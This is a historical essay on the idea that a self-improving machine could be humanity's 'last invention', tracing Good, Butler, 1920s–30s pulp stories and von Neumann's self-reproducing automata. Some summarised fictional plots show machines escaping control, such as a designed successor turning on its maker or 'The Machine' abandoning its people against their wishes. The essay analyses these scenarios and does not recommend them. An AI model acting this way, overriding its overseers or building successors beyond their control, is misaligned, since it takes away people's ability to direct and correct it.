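# Whether machines could make human invention obsolete: the history of the idea

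## What the claim says and what it assumes

The last invention is a machine that invents so well that people need invent nothing after it. The phrase comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every kind of thinking would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the sentence. Magazine writers had already built stories on the idea in the 1920s, and after Good, futurists, economists and people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence took it up. They did not all mean the same thing by it, partly because "inventing" covers several kinds of work and "obsolete" has more than one sense.

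### The steps of an invention

On a snowy day in 1902 Mary Anderson, a visitor from Birmingham, Alabama, was riding a streetcar in New York. According to the family's version, which her great-great-niece tells in Connecticut Public's *Alabama Woman Stuck In NYC Traffic In 1902 Invented The Windshield Wiper* (2017), the driver kept having to get out and clean the windshield, which made the car late. Every passenger could see this, but Anderson noticed a need because she took it as a problem that somebody might solve. Then she had the idea of a blade that the driver could work without leaving his place.

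Designing came next. At home Anderson sketched the device and wrote a description. According to the patent text in the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Mary Anderson*, the driver turns a handle inside the car to sweep rubbers across the outside of the glass, and a spring holds them against it. The spring has to press hard enough to clean but give enough to ride over an obstruction. The right pressure depends on ice and wet rubber, and one finds it by testing. Making the device was a further step. Anderson had a model built, but according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Mary Anderson*, nobody ever put her version into production.

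Anderson's windshield wiper failed at first because others did not think it was worth having. The Patent Office granted her a patent in November 1903, but the firm Dinning and Eckenstein then told her that it did not think the device "of such commercial value as would warrant our undertaking its sale". (The Encyclopedia of Alabama says she apparently tried to sell it only once, to a Canadian firm in 1905; the National Inventors Hall of Fame mentions many rejection letters.) Few Americans owned a car at the time, and some people thought a moving blade would distract the driver. The patent ran out in 1920, and Cadillac made wipers standard in 1922. The wipers on many early cars closely resembled Anderson's, but more people were driving by then. A machine that produced her drawing in a second would not have changed the firm's answer in 1905.

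### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Human invention could become obsolete in three senses. People might no longer need to invent, because a machine will invent whatever they want. They might be unable to compete, because the machine's inventions arrive sooner, cost less or work better. Or they might stop inventing. Portrait painting shows that the first two can happen without the third. Once cameras were common, nobody needed a painter to get a likeness, and no painter could match the camera for speed, yet people still paint portraits and sit for them.

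Good's sentence is only about whether people need to invent. People might keep inventing when they no longer need to, and they could still be needed even if machines invent better. If machine time is scarce and there is more to invent than the machines can get to, a slower human inventor still has useful work. People might also stop while they were still needed, because they were discouraged or life had become too comfortable. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Showing that people cannot compete requires comparing their results with the machine's. Showing that nobody needs them requires knowing what the machine costs, who may use it and what it leaves undone. Whether they stop depends a good deal on what they enjoy and what others will pay for.

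### The five conditions

The claim that such a machine would make human invention obsolete holds only if five conditions do.

1. Inventing is work that a machine can do. Ada Lovelace denied in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could originate anything, and if the same is true of every machine the claim fails at the start.
2. A machine comes to do all of it better than any person, including the design of machines. If designing machines stayed a human skill, people would still have the next machine to invent, and this one would not be the last.
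3. Thinking is enough, or the machine can also test and build. A perfect reasoner with no workshop would still be waiting for someone to try the spring on an icy window.
4. The machine goes on serving human ends. Inventions that it makes for some other purpose, or keeps to itself, do not relieve people of anything.
5. What people are not needed for has thereby become obsolete.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) supports the part about machine design by counting design among the intellectual activities. A machine that surpasses people at all such activities must therefore surpass them at designing machines. The inference is valid, but it assumes that one machine will surpass people at every intellectual activity, and it leaves out testing and building.

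The word "all" makes the claim a strong one. Drawing a wiper is plainly part of inventing it, but it is less clear that a machine could take over noticing the need and judging the result. Arguably it could, since Dinning and Eckenstein were making a forecast about customers that proved wrong in the long run, and a machine with better information might have made a good one. But even if a machine could have predicted in 1903 that drivers would one day want clear glass in the rain, it could not have wanted it on their behalf. Whether people keep a share in inventing, however capable machines become, depends on whether one counts that wanting as part of inventing or as placing an order, which any customer can do.

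Observation can in principle settle whether a machine invents, how well, and whether it can run its own experiments. Whether it serves human ends is harder to check, since good behaviour so far is weak evidence about a more capable successor. If a machine surpassed every human inventor but did not serve people, they would badly need to invent a way to control it. Human inventors would then be more necessary than ever, even though they were obsolete in the sense that the machine outperformed them.

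The step from "not needed" to "obsolete" depends on a judgement about what inventing is for, which no experiment can test. If the only point is to have products such as wipers, there is no reason for a person to invent them when a machine would do it better. But many people invent partly for its own sake, and a better machine doesn't take that away. Calling human invention obsolete therefore assumes that only the products matter. Good didn't need that assumption, because he wrote only that people need not invent.

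### The belief that inventions will run out

An older belief, that nothing is left to invent, sounds similar. Charles Duell, who headed the US Patent Office from 1898 to 1901, almost certainly never told President McKinley in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented", though the remark is attributed to him. For *A Patently False Patent Myth*, the retired librarian Samuel Sass (1989) checked Duell's report for 1899 and found that Duell had asked Congress to encourage inventors. The report also shows that the number of patents rose from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, with an increase of about 3,000 in the last year. Barry Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* includes Duell's 1902 prediction that all earlier advances would look "totally insignificant" beside those of the new century.

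Sass had seen the quotation in a company's 1985 magazine advertisements. When he asked for its source, the advertising manager sent him to two books. The later book had copied the earlier one, which gave no source. Barry Popik has since found the story in a 1976 newspaper, which attributes the remark to an unnamed director of the Patent Office, and the exact words in a joke in *Punch's Almanack for 1899*. In the joke, a self-declared genius walks into a publisher's office, where the office boy tells him that machinery looks after the pictures. When the genius asks for a clerk who can examine patents, the boy replies that this is quite unnecessary because everything that can be invented has been invented.

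The legend is older than the joke. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found it in a New York journal of 1883. In that version, a patent examiner of about 1843 decides that the human mind has reached the limit of its inventive power, resigns, and takes up portrait painting as a safer trade. Henry Ellsworth, the patent commissioner in 1843, did write that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Eber Jeffery investigated the story in 1940 and found no official who had resigned for such a reason. He took Ellsworth's sentence as a rhetorical flourish about how fast patents were multiplying. The rest of Ellsworth's report supports this reading, since it names fields in which he expected more patents.

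People who believe that inventions will run out think that little is left to invent, for people or machines. Good instead expected his machine to design better machines, so that inventions would come faster than ever while people contributed less and less. If he was right, the examiner in the story would have had more applications than he could read, rather than losing his job for lack of them.

### What twentieth-century writers inherited

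Jonathan Swift had already made fun of a machine for producing knowledge in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726, reproduced on Luminarium). At an academy in Lagado, a professor shows Gulliver a frame twenty feet square, filled with small wooden blocks on wires. Papers pasted on the blocks carry every word of the language in all its forms. For six hours a day, forty pupils turn iron handles to rearrange the words. After each turn, thirty-six of them search the lines for three or four words together that might form part of a sentence, and dictate what they find to the other four. The professor boasts that the machine would let the most ignorant person write books on philosophy, law or mathematics "without the least assistance from genius or study".

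So far the professor has several large volumes of broken sentences. The engine only shuffles words, and the pupils have to recognise sense when they see it, which is the work he thinks he has abolished. He wants to build five hundred frames, which at the same staffing would need 20,000 pupils, 18,000 of them reading. More frames would produce more combinations, but each would still need just as much judging. Swift meant the passage as satire on learned projects, but it raises a real difficulty for the idea that a machine can do the work of inventing. Producing candidates is easy, but somebody or something must still pick out the good ones.

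By contrast, Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent five years in New Zealand as a young man, described machines that improve without limit. In January 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published an unsigned article, reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). It quoted the philosopher Dugald Stewart's remark that human invention might be limited, like a barrel-organ, to a set number of tunes, and called Darwin's theory of evolution one of the old tunes. Butler wrote in to defend Darwin. In June he presented his picture of improving machines in a letter to the paper that applied Darwin's theory to machinery.

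In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler traced the development of machines from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day. Machines had come that far in a fraction of the time that animals and plants would take, with human use playing the part of natural selection. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them for food, repair and the production of their young, and this last task "will remain always in our hands". A few lines later he was less sure, because machinery was already helping to make machinery and might eventually develop reproductive organs of its own, though he thought that day very remote. He added that more people every day were devoting their whole working lives to developing machines,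 and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

Butler's people therefore lose their mastery over machines but go on inventing them. Good hoped for nearly the reverse, a machine that takes over the inventing and stays under control. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) takes the argument further, but people remain the inventors. Tim Taylor and Dorin show in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that Butler now thought of machines as reproducing collectively, the way a society does, since almost every machine was made with the help of other machines. But making a machine is different from designing a better one. In *Erewhon*, people still spend "an incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on the improvements because they believe they profit from it.

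It is doubtful how seriously Butler meant any of this. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had worked it out "for mere fun", to show how plausible a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition. But he had a reason to play it down, because reviewers had accused him of mocking Darwin and he was anxious to deny it. Taylor and Dorin write that he wrestled with the subject for the rest of his career, and that in 1865 he had tried out the contrary view that machines are extensions of the human body. Later writers could use the argument whether or not he believed it. E. M. Forster, for example, acknowledged Butler's influence on his own work.

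One Victorian did imagine machines that improve without anyone improving them. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described to a Cambridge debating society a machine of wheels and bands that learns from experience and might make others like itself. The copies would differ slightly by accident and the better ones would last longer, so the machines would improve by natural selection. This is still far from a machine that deliberately designs its successor. Almost no later writer can have borrowed the idea, because Marshall's paper was not printed until 1994.

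## Stories and essays in which machines take over inventing, 1909 to 1939

In *Erewhon*, Butler left the improvement of machines to people, but in "The Thought Machine", a story published half a century later, the machines work out the improvements themselves. The story, five and a half pages long, appeared in the American magazine *Amazing Stories* in February 1927. Its narrator looks back on a fallen civilisation, and its writer fittingly signed it Ammianus Marcellinus, the name of a fourth-century Roman historian. A review of the issue, *Amazing Stories, February 1927* (2020), gives the writer's real name as Aaron Nadel.

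### Machines that explain how to build better machines

Amazing Stories' *Amazing Histories, February 1927* retells the plot at length. Henry Smith, a scientist, is so deep in thought that he has little time for his girlfriend Tina, a flapper, who suggests in frustration that he invent a machine to do his thinking for him. He spends twenty years on it. The finished "Psychomach" costs five million dollars, has a hundred thousand parts, fills a circus tent and performs "nearly all the simpler operations of the human mind". Frank R. Paul's illustration for the magazine shows gears, drive belts and a device that Ptak, who writes about old science books, takes to be a Millionaire, a calculating machine of the period. Smith's critics ask why anyone should spend five million dollars on something that everybody already has inside his own head.

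The Psychomach's first users write films, edit tabloids or compose popular songs, trades that the writer evidently did not admire, and the machine proves able to take over their work. Psychologists like it too, because it supports their theory that the human mind is only a machine. If they are right, a machine can certainly invent, and the rest of the plot assumes this. After Smith dies, later generations improve his design until the machines "threw up their own questions like minds, and like minds answered them". In Mary Anderson's case, that would mean identifying the problem of the dirty windshield as well as designing the wiper.

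"The Psychomachs themselves told how to build better Psychomachs", the narrator goes on. With the work-machines of the year 2000 to help, building them was "a merely mechanical task that could have been accomplished by Tina". People had nothing to do but sit under the palm trees. This is one of the closest versions of the claim to Good's from these decades. The machines invent everything, including their successors. Other machines do most of the construction, and all of them go on serving their owners. Good also expected ability to grow rapidly as each machine designed a better one. The narrator of 1927 describes progress that rolls on "unendingly" but doesn't suggest that it gets out of hand.

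The trouble comes from the people, who turn into "things with the minds and characters of Tina, but without her energy" and cannot live without their machines. An unforeseen calamity then destroys the machines, most of civilisation, and so much knowledge that the survivors no longer know what the calamity was. According to the 2020 review, humanity has gone back to living in tribes, and only priests can read. They have the old books but cannot understand them well enough to repair anything. The narrator hopes that the priesthood will rebuild civilisation, and supposes that "we shall have to invent some forms of religious mummery for the crowd".

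The story's argument has two weaknesses. First, people who don't need to think won't necessarily stop thinking, just as portrait painters didn't stop painting. The writer avoids this objection by making Tina stand for everyone, and he gives his narrator's contempt for her in place of a reason. Second, the argument depends on the calamity, which machines that had "the solution of the ultimate riddles of the universe" in view might have foreseen, or at least prepared for by leaving repair instructions that a priest could follow. Without the calamity, people would not have noticed any harm from the decline.

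### Repairing, copying and designing

E. M. Forster had told a similar story of dependence in "The Machine Stops" (1909). His people live underground in separate apartments, where a single Machine supplies everything they need, and they pass the time exchanging ideas, mostly about the history of the world before the Machine. The Machine repairs itself through a "mending apparatus", and as Taylor and Dorin describe the plot, the end comes when that apparatus falls into disrepair. Forster was concerned with what happens to people who cannot repair the Machine they live in, and he says very little about who designs it. He mentions in passing that it evolves new food-tubes, medicine-tubes and even "nerve-centres", but he does not explain how, so the story is hardly a test of whether a machine can invent.

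Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", is clearer about who designs the machines. The robots, which are made of biochemical parts, do most of the work in the factory that produces them, and people keep only the senior posts. But the robots can make more of themselves only with a formula for "living material" that the founder, Rossum, wrote down and locked in a safe. When they rebel and surround the factory, the people inside have nothing else to bargain with. The robots rebel because one of the factory's scientists has tried giving them pain and irritability. Čapek's plot therefore does not meet two of the five conditions, since the machines cannot design machines and do not go on serving people. Taylor and Dorin found that Čapek was the only writer in their survey who gave much attention to the possibility that people might control how machines multiply.

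Machines that make machines were an old subject by then. In his 1844 novel *Coningsby*, Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, described the factories of Manchester and called the sight of machines making machines "the mystery of mysteries". Like Forster's mending apparatus, such machines do not threaten inventors. A lathe can cut parts for another lathe, but somebody still has to design the second one.

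### Wright's last draughtsman

In "Automata", a story by the British writer S. Fowler Wright that *Weird Tales* published in September 1929, machines design their own offspring. Glenn (2022) summarises the story's three episodes in *Radium Age AI*. In the first, set in the near future, a Dr Tilwin tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will soon take over what people regard as their own. In the second, intelligent machines are everywhere and children have become rare. In the third, almost nobody is left. One of the last people alive is assigned to draw a picture, one of the few tasks machines cannot perform, because it requires imagination. He faces execution for failing to finish it properly.

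Wright reasons by analogy with the horse, which died out after the steam plough and the motor car arrived. Few people realised that this "logically foreshadowed" their own end. Butler had also used the horse, but as an animal whose master treats it well. Wright's version is harsher and assumes, without defence, that people stand to machines as horses stood to cars. Unlike people, horses did not own the machines that replaced them or decide how many offspring to have. Wright half concedes this in his account of the early fighting, when some people were using machines to defeat others. The machines were still "directed and controlled by the men that made them", and the men on their side shared the victory. The story's empty nurseries also partly reflect Wright's opposition to birth control, of which Glenn notes he was a fierce critic.

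The drawing is the most interesting part of the story for a history of invention, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest. Taylor and Dorin stress that Wright's machines design their own descendants. If designing a new machine requires imagination, they should be able to draw a picture. If calculation and trial are enough, then most inventing may not require imagination either, and the last human skill is worth less than it seems. It is also unclear why the machines want a drawing. Wright reverses the usual arrangement by having a machine order the work and a man supply the idea on pain of death.

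The story's forecast about drawing was wrong. Glenn's 2022 article includes pictures that he describes as AI-assisted, one of them made from the request "Discontented machine circa 1900", though a person still typed it. Writers had stopped treating art as safe from machines long before that. According to the SF Encyclopedia, machines replace artists in numerous stories written after the Second World War.

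### Campbell's machines and the human hunch

John W. Campbell, later an influential editor of science fiction, also reserved one talent for people and described it more exactly. His story *The Last Evolution* (1932) is set in 2538, when machines that think for themselves provide everything. Only two million people remain, down from nearly ten billion in 2100. Most of them play games, but a few do science alongside the machines. A machine can start from any idea, however simple, and reason slowly but unfailingly to the correct conclusion. A person can jump to the conclusion first, "without knowing the why, nor the how". Campbell considered these two kinds of imagination, and in the story science needs both.

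Then invaders arrive from another star with a ray that kills everything alive and leaves machines unharmed. The machines are slow to understand the attack because their makers built them to co-operate, and they find it hard to see why anyone would destroy in order to possess. A human scientist named Roal is the one who recognises it as an invasion. The machines then solve the first part of the problem very quickly. While they and the humans are still discussing the enemy's protective screen, a machine called X-5638 rebuilds itself to produce the same screen, using elements it has transmuted from the soil. Roal remarks that people take thousands of years to change themselves.

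The energy source behind the enemy's weapons is a harder problem. Nearly all the machines join in building a new one, F-1, and fill its memory with six centuries of human research and a century of joint research, which takes a day. F-1 first asks Roal what he is thinking. Roal is lying on a couch, wondering why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls all the way into the proton. He suggests that if the two came close enough, they might bend space so sharply that they would end up in a new space. The physics is fanciful, but F-1 sees that the idea contains a step "that no logic can justly ascend", though it is perfect when one works backwards from it.

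Campbell had noticed that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In *The Last Evolution*, a person proposes the answer and the machine recognises that it is right, whereas Swift had left the checking to pupils. If discovery generally worked as it does in Campbell's story, people would remain necessary however fast machines became, because even a machine with perfect logic would need a person's hunch to check. But Campbell gives no reason why a machine could not produce hunches itself. A machine that is good at recognising correct answers could also try a great many guesses, including illogical ones, and keep those that pass.

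With Roal's idea, F-1 builds a smaller machine, F-2, and burns out its own generators doing it. F-2 judges that F-1 is not worth repairing, because "my type is better", and dissolves it. F-2 then makes a third machine to act as a ruler. A problem that had defeated people for seven centuries is solved in one night, and Roal describes the machines as a new kind of flesh that "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". Taylor and Dorin point out that in stories like this one, self-design lets machine evolution speed up.

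F-2 then reproduces the death ray, kills a guinea pig with it, and announces that it believes no screen can stop the beam. Its one experiment has shown only that the ray can kill, and the invaders do have a screen that stops it. By the time F-2 works out how to make one, it can protect only two people, Roal and his colleague Trest, and everyone else on Earth dies. Campbell had described machines as always reaching the correct conclusion, and perhaps F-2 does eventually, but too late to save anyone else. In this story, thinking alone is not enough, even for a machine that can build whatever it imagines.

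The story tests the fourth condition in a stranger way. Roal has spoken of a machine made of "pure, living force", and F-2 tries to make one, using a power plant nearly five hundred feet high. The first attempt produces a glowing ball about a foot across, which tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and that it can exist alone, then attacks. F-2 destroys it with a much stronger beam from the power plant and tries again. The second ball is gentle. It tells F-2, "once you came near destroying all things", and leaves to send the invaders home without killing any of them.

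A machine designs a better machine, which turns on it, and disaster is avoided because the designer still has the more powerful weapon. Campbell does not explain why the second attempt succeeds when the first failed. F-2 has no method for making a successor that will behave, and it could hardly have relied on overpowering the second ball, which seems to have infinite power. The golden ball carries on in the name of the race that made the machines, but by then only two people are left for it to serve. F-2, the last of its type, tells the story about 125,000 years later, when countless millions of beings of pure force live in the Solar System. Campbell does not mention whether they have had any new ideas without anyone like Roal.

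### Why the people decline

Campbell's people of 2538 are idle but not stupid. He writes that a million years of training "does not slough quickly from any form of life", so they put their energy into mock battles and athletics. Three years later he imagined idle people declining in "The Machine", one of three linked stories, which he published in *Astounding* in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, a race much like humans builds a thinking machine and has it make better versions of itself. It eventually meets all the basic needs of the people in its care. They play physical games, pursue love affairs, lose their intelligence and their manners, and come to worship the Machine as a god. The Machine concludes that its presence is harming them, and leaves so that they can learn to live on their own.

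The story meets nearly all of the claim's conditions. The Machine invents, improves itself, builds what it designs, and cares about the people it looks after, who no longer need to invent. But it decides that the need was good for them and restores it by leaving. This shows an ambiguity in the fourth condition, because serving people's interests can conflict with doing what they ask. These people presumably wanted the Machine to stay. It was kinder than an obedient machine, which would have let them go on declining, but nobody could tell it what to do. The docility that Good asked for would have prevented it from leaving for their benefit.

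The belief behind these plots, that people deteriorate once machines do everything for them, was already circulating in the nineteenth century. Butler worried in *Erewhon* that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that weak bodies would survive as well as strong ones, and the race would degenerate. George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), includes a dialogue about self-reproducing machines, mass unemployment, and the wasting of human minds and bodies. When someone asks where such ideas come from, the narrator answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

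The decline could come from a loss of intelligence or a loss of skills, and the stories seldom distinguish the two. Butler had natural selection in mind, which works on bodies over many generations. Skills can vanish much faster, because even able people will not know how to repair a machine if nobody teaches them. The priests in "The Thought Machine" have lost a skill of this kind. People can guard against losing skills by teaching somebody repair, even if the machines are better at it, just as sailors may still learn to navigate by the stars. A few competent mechanics would have saved Forster's civilisation. A loss of intelligence would be much harder to undo, and Campbell's Machine leaves on the assumption that its people have not suffered one, since otherwise its departure would kill them.

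None of these writers had evidence that people lose the ability or inclination to invent when they no longer need to. They were extrapolating from what they disliked about their own time, such as popular songs or birth control. Campbell changed the outcome between 1932 and 1935 without any new facts about human nature, which suggests how freely a writer could choose it. The stories are better evidence that the worry was common than that it was justified. They also show that the worry didn't depend on how well the machines worked, because in "The Machine" and "The Thought Machine" people decline even though the machines do exactly what their builders hoped.

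### The search for a first story

Taylor and Dorin, whose survey runs from the 1840s to the 1950s, call "Automata" "perhaps the first" story in the American pulp magazines about self-reproducing and evolving machines. They need the "perhaps" because "The Thought Machine", which they do not discuss, had machines explaining how to build better machines more than two and a half years earlier. They also acknowledge that they searched mainly in English. Glenn's list includes Guy Dent's British novel *Emperor of the If* (1926), in which self-reproducing machines rule over people, who had first moved inside machines to escape poison gas. It also includes a Hungarian book, Frigyes Karinthy's *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), in which Gulliver lands on a planet of benevolent machine-folk who regard organic life as a disease of matter. Karinthy does not say where the machines came from or who designed them.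 A story in a language that nobody has searched may well predate all of these.

Many machines in the fiction of these years think, fight or govern but invent little. In Michael Williams's "The Mind Machine" (1919), a doctor has built a living machine to run complicated operations. Revolutionaries try to use such machines to seize an industrial cartel, and the machines drive everyone out of the cities. In Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930), a giant mechanical brain heads a communal society but does not do all the research. People bring it proposals, and those with strong projects may win the right to carry them out under its direction, so the machine acts as something like a funding committee. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), which repeats Butler's joke, stranded robots from another world laugh at humans for thinking they are the masters of machines, when in fact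 machines are "evolving with humans doing all work".

Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939) is the bleakest of the tales about design. People have died out, and the robots they built are corroding. The robots try to design and make more of their kind before they fall apart, but they fail because they still need human inventors. Wright, Campbell and "The Thought Machine" all assume that a machine able to think would also be able to design. Good later remarked that people had seldom made his point outside science fiction. Even within science fiction, only a minority of the machines that Taylor and Dorin and Glenn describe design other machines.

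### What the essayists left to people

Essayists of the time were more interested in the machines that already existed. In *Ouroboros* (1926), the American journalist Garet Garrett imagines a visitor from another planet touring the car factories of Detroit. The people there say that a horse is born but an automobile is made, because they make it themselves. The visitor is not convinced, since people also perform acts without which there would be no children, and nobody claims to make children. Perhaps they are only the fathers of automobiles. In this chapter, "The Machine As If", Garrett allows that machines' powers of reproduction and variation may not be their own, but he writes that they behave "as if governed by an active biological principle". He says that any machine is two or three times as efficient as its ancestor of twenty-five years before, and that now and then a new species appears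 "with no visible ancestor".

A machine with no apparent predecessor usually has an identifiable inventor, and Garrett's best example of progress also depends on one. A good machine-made watch costs fifty dollars, and a million people want one at that price. Once they all have watches, sales fall off. Then "someone with the idea" sees that taking mechanical production further would allow a ten-dollar watch, which twenty million people would buy. When that market is full, somebody thinks of a two-dollar watch, which a hundred million would buy. The machinery creates the pressure to find the next idea, because an expensive factory pays only if it produces large quantities, but a person has to supply the idea. Garrett's machines therefore do not meet the second of the five conditions, though the biological language tends to hide this.

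Garrett thought desire had become scarce. His neighbours in rural New Jersey were already in debt when a salesman sold them self-playing pianos on instalments. Garrett watched one go into a farmer's cottage, slightly damaged by the tiny doorway, and the next day he could hear a Liszt rhapsody from his own window. The factory had made more pianos than people wanted to buy, so somebody had to persuade them to want more. He observed that the greatest rewards in business went to anyone who could make millions of people want something they had not missed the day before. In Garrett's account, people still have their own desires, but other people have made an industry of telling them what to want, and a machine might learn to do that job too.

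Garrett also found that machines had not freed people from work. "Plenty he has achieved", he wrote of mankind. "Toil he has not escaped." Factory hours had fallen from ten or twelve a day to eight, but he argued that eight hours of continuous work all year round still took more effort than farmers had once put into the soil. He offered no measurements, and the comparison probably depends on which farmers one picks. But his general observation was a fair objection to the storytellers. After a century of labour-saving inventions, people had more things but still had plenty of work, because they used the saving to produce more. A machine that could do all the inventing might not have the same result, since the work that remained in 1926 was work that machines could not yet do.

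Garrett also thought that people had lost control of the machine, and that it did not need to think for this to happen. He wrote of man and the machine, "Its pulsations he controls; its consequences so far have controlled him." A driver can start and stop an engine, but no industrial country could stop building engines while its rivals kept building them. Garrett reckoned that if every machine vanished, half the people alive would die within a week. Čapek's machines stop serving human ends because they come to hate people, whereas Garrett's have no feelings and the problem is competition between their owners.

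*Ouroboros* appeared in To-day and To-morrow, a British series of short books about the future. H. Stafford Hatfield's *Automaton* (1928), in the same series, discussed the future of the mechanical man and the idea of a mechanical brain. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal looked furthest ahead in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), which Arthur C. Clarke later called "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made". Bernal imagined hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. A globe would repair itself, collect meteors for raw material, and eventually build further globes. As they multiplied they would grow different from one another and compete for sunlight, and some would set off for other stars.

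This looks like Butler's evolution of machines on a grand scale, but people live inside the globes and run them. Bernal expected scientists to create artificial life but keep it "ancillary to human activity", with no freedom to evolve except in experiments. He thought people would replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts, and he did not propose a machine that would do the inventing in their place. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he wrote, and he saw mechanical man as the true continuation of evolution. He thought the chief obstacle was psychological, because mechanisation had already aroused "quite real distaste and hatred".

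Bernal's proposal makes the second condition harder to apply, because comparing the best machine with the best person requires being able to tell them apart. If an inventor has replaced most of her body, and then perhaps parts of what she thinks with, whether her inventions count as human or mechanical depends on how one defines a person. Bernal would have counted her as human. He also allowed that some people might give up science and art for a simpler life closer to nature, and that the species might even divide in two. In that case one branch would have chosen to stop inventing, while the technological branch would continue in bodies that Butler might have taken for machines.

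## Can a machine design something better than itself? 1945 to 1960

In Campbell's 1932 story, a machine builds a better machine in one night, but Campbell never explains how. There was a respectable reason to think this was impossible. On this view, a maker must be more complex than anything it makes, because it has to contain the whole plan of the product as well as whatever it needs to carry out the plan. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it cuts. If the rule held for every machine, each generation that machines designed would be simpler than the one before. People would eventually have to start inventing again, so no machine could be the last invention.

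Ada Lovelace had raised a related doubt, about ideas rather than complexity. In 1843 she translated the military engineer Luigi Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed. The translation appeared with her own notes as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. In Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces, she warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the Engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform".

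She did think the Engine could contribute indirectly to discovery. A few lines later, in a passage included in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she wrote that mathematicians would have to rearrange their formulae to suit the machine, and that this would throw many subjects into a new light. The new ideas would still come from people. *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* makes clear that nobody ever built the Engine at full scale, so nobody could test her judgement by running it.

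### Von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann described and then answered the objection that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. An automaton that produces another, he said, must contain a complete description of it, along with arrangements for interpreting the description and acting on it. One would therefore expect "a certain degenerating tendency" in complexity as automata make automata. But living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and their descendants have become more complex over long periods of evolution, so he looked for the mistake in the reasoning.

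His model was a proof that the British mathematician Alan Turing had published about twelve years earlier. Turing imagined a device with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes marks on a long paper tape, one square at a time. He proved that a single device of this kind can do everything that any other can, even one twice its size. Every such device has a finite description, and a "universal" one can read another's description from its tape, which supplies the extra complexity, and then behave as the other would. Von Neumann thought this no more mysterious than the ability to read a dictionary and a grammar and follow their instructions.

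Turing's device produces only marks, whereas von Neumann wanted automata that produce automata. He supposed that about a dozen kinds of simple part were floating in large numbers in a reservoir, and described a machine with three components:

- A, a constructor. Given a description of any automaton made from these parts, it assembles that automaton.
- B, a copier. It duplicates any description, much as an office machine duplicates a punched tape.
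- C, a controller. It makes A build what the description specifies, makes B copy the description, puts the copy into the new automaton, and releases it.

The description is itself an arrangement of parts that stands in for a tape. Call the three components together D. Given the description of a clock, D will build a clock and put a copy of the description inside it. Now write I(D) for the description of D, and insert that instead. A builds a second D, B copies I(D), and C puts the copy into the second D and cuts it loose:

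D + I(D) → D + I(D), and another D + I(D)

The machine has reproduced itself completely, description included.

The solution works because D uses one description in two ways, as instructions for A to follow and as marks for B to copy. Without B, A would have to build the entire offspring from instructions, including the description it carries. The description would then have to include a description of itself, which would include another, without end. B avoids this regress by copying the marks without acting on them, so I(D) need only describe D. Copying alone would produce descriptions but no machines. Von Neumann pointed out that the procedure is not circular, because D is already complete when its description is written, and adding the description does not change D.

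In a manuscript of 1952 and 1953, von Neumann explained why the copier should work from a description of the machine rather than from the machine itself. To copy the machine directly, the copier would have to probe every part, which could set the machine going and change what the copier was trying to record, whereas a description stays still. He had already compared the description to a gene, and copying it to a cell duplicating its genetic material. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote the biologist Sydney Brenner drawing the same distinction in 2012: the code in a cell "contains only a description of the executive function, not the function itself".

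With a small change to its description, so that it covers both D and some other automaton F, the machine will reproduce itself and also build an F. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, calls this kind of general-purpose manufacturing machine a "maker-replicator" and traces the concept to von Neumann. If a random error occurs in the part of the description that covers F, the offspring will make a slightly different product and pass the difference on, while an error in the part that covers D usually makes the offspring unable to reproduce.

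### Where a better description would come from

Von Neumann concluded that automata above a minimum level of complication can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities", while those below it can probably make only simpler ones. He went further in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of artificial intelligence, quotes him as saying that above a critical size the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others "of higher potentialities than itself". The timeline presents this as very close to the intelligence explosion that Good described ten years later.

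The wording is close, but the proof supports less than the wording suggests. Von Neumann had shown that no law of logic prevents a machine from building something more complex than itself, because the added complexity can come from the description it is given. He had not shown that anyone, or anything, would find a better description. D builds whatever its description specifies, whether the result is a good machine or a bad one. It could have produced thousands of windshield wipers from Mary Anderson's drawing, but it could not have made the drawing itself, except by an accident in copying the plans for something else.

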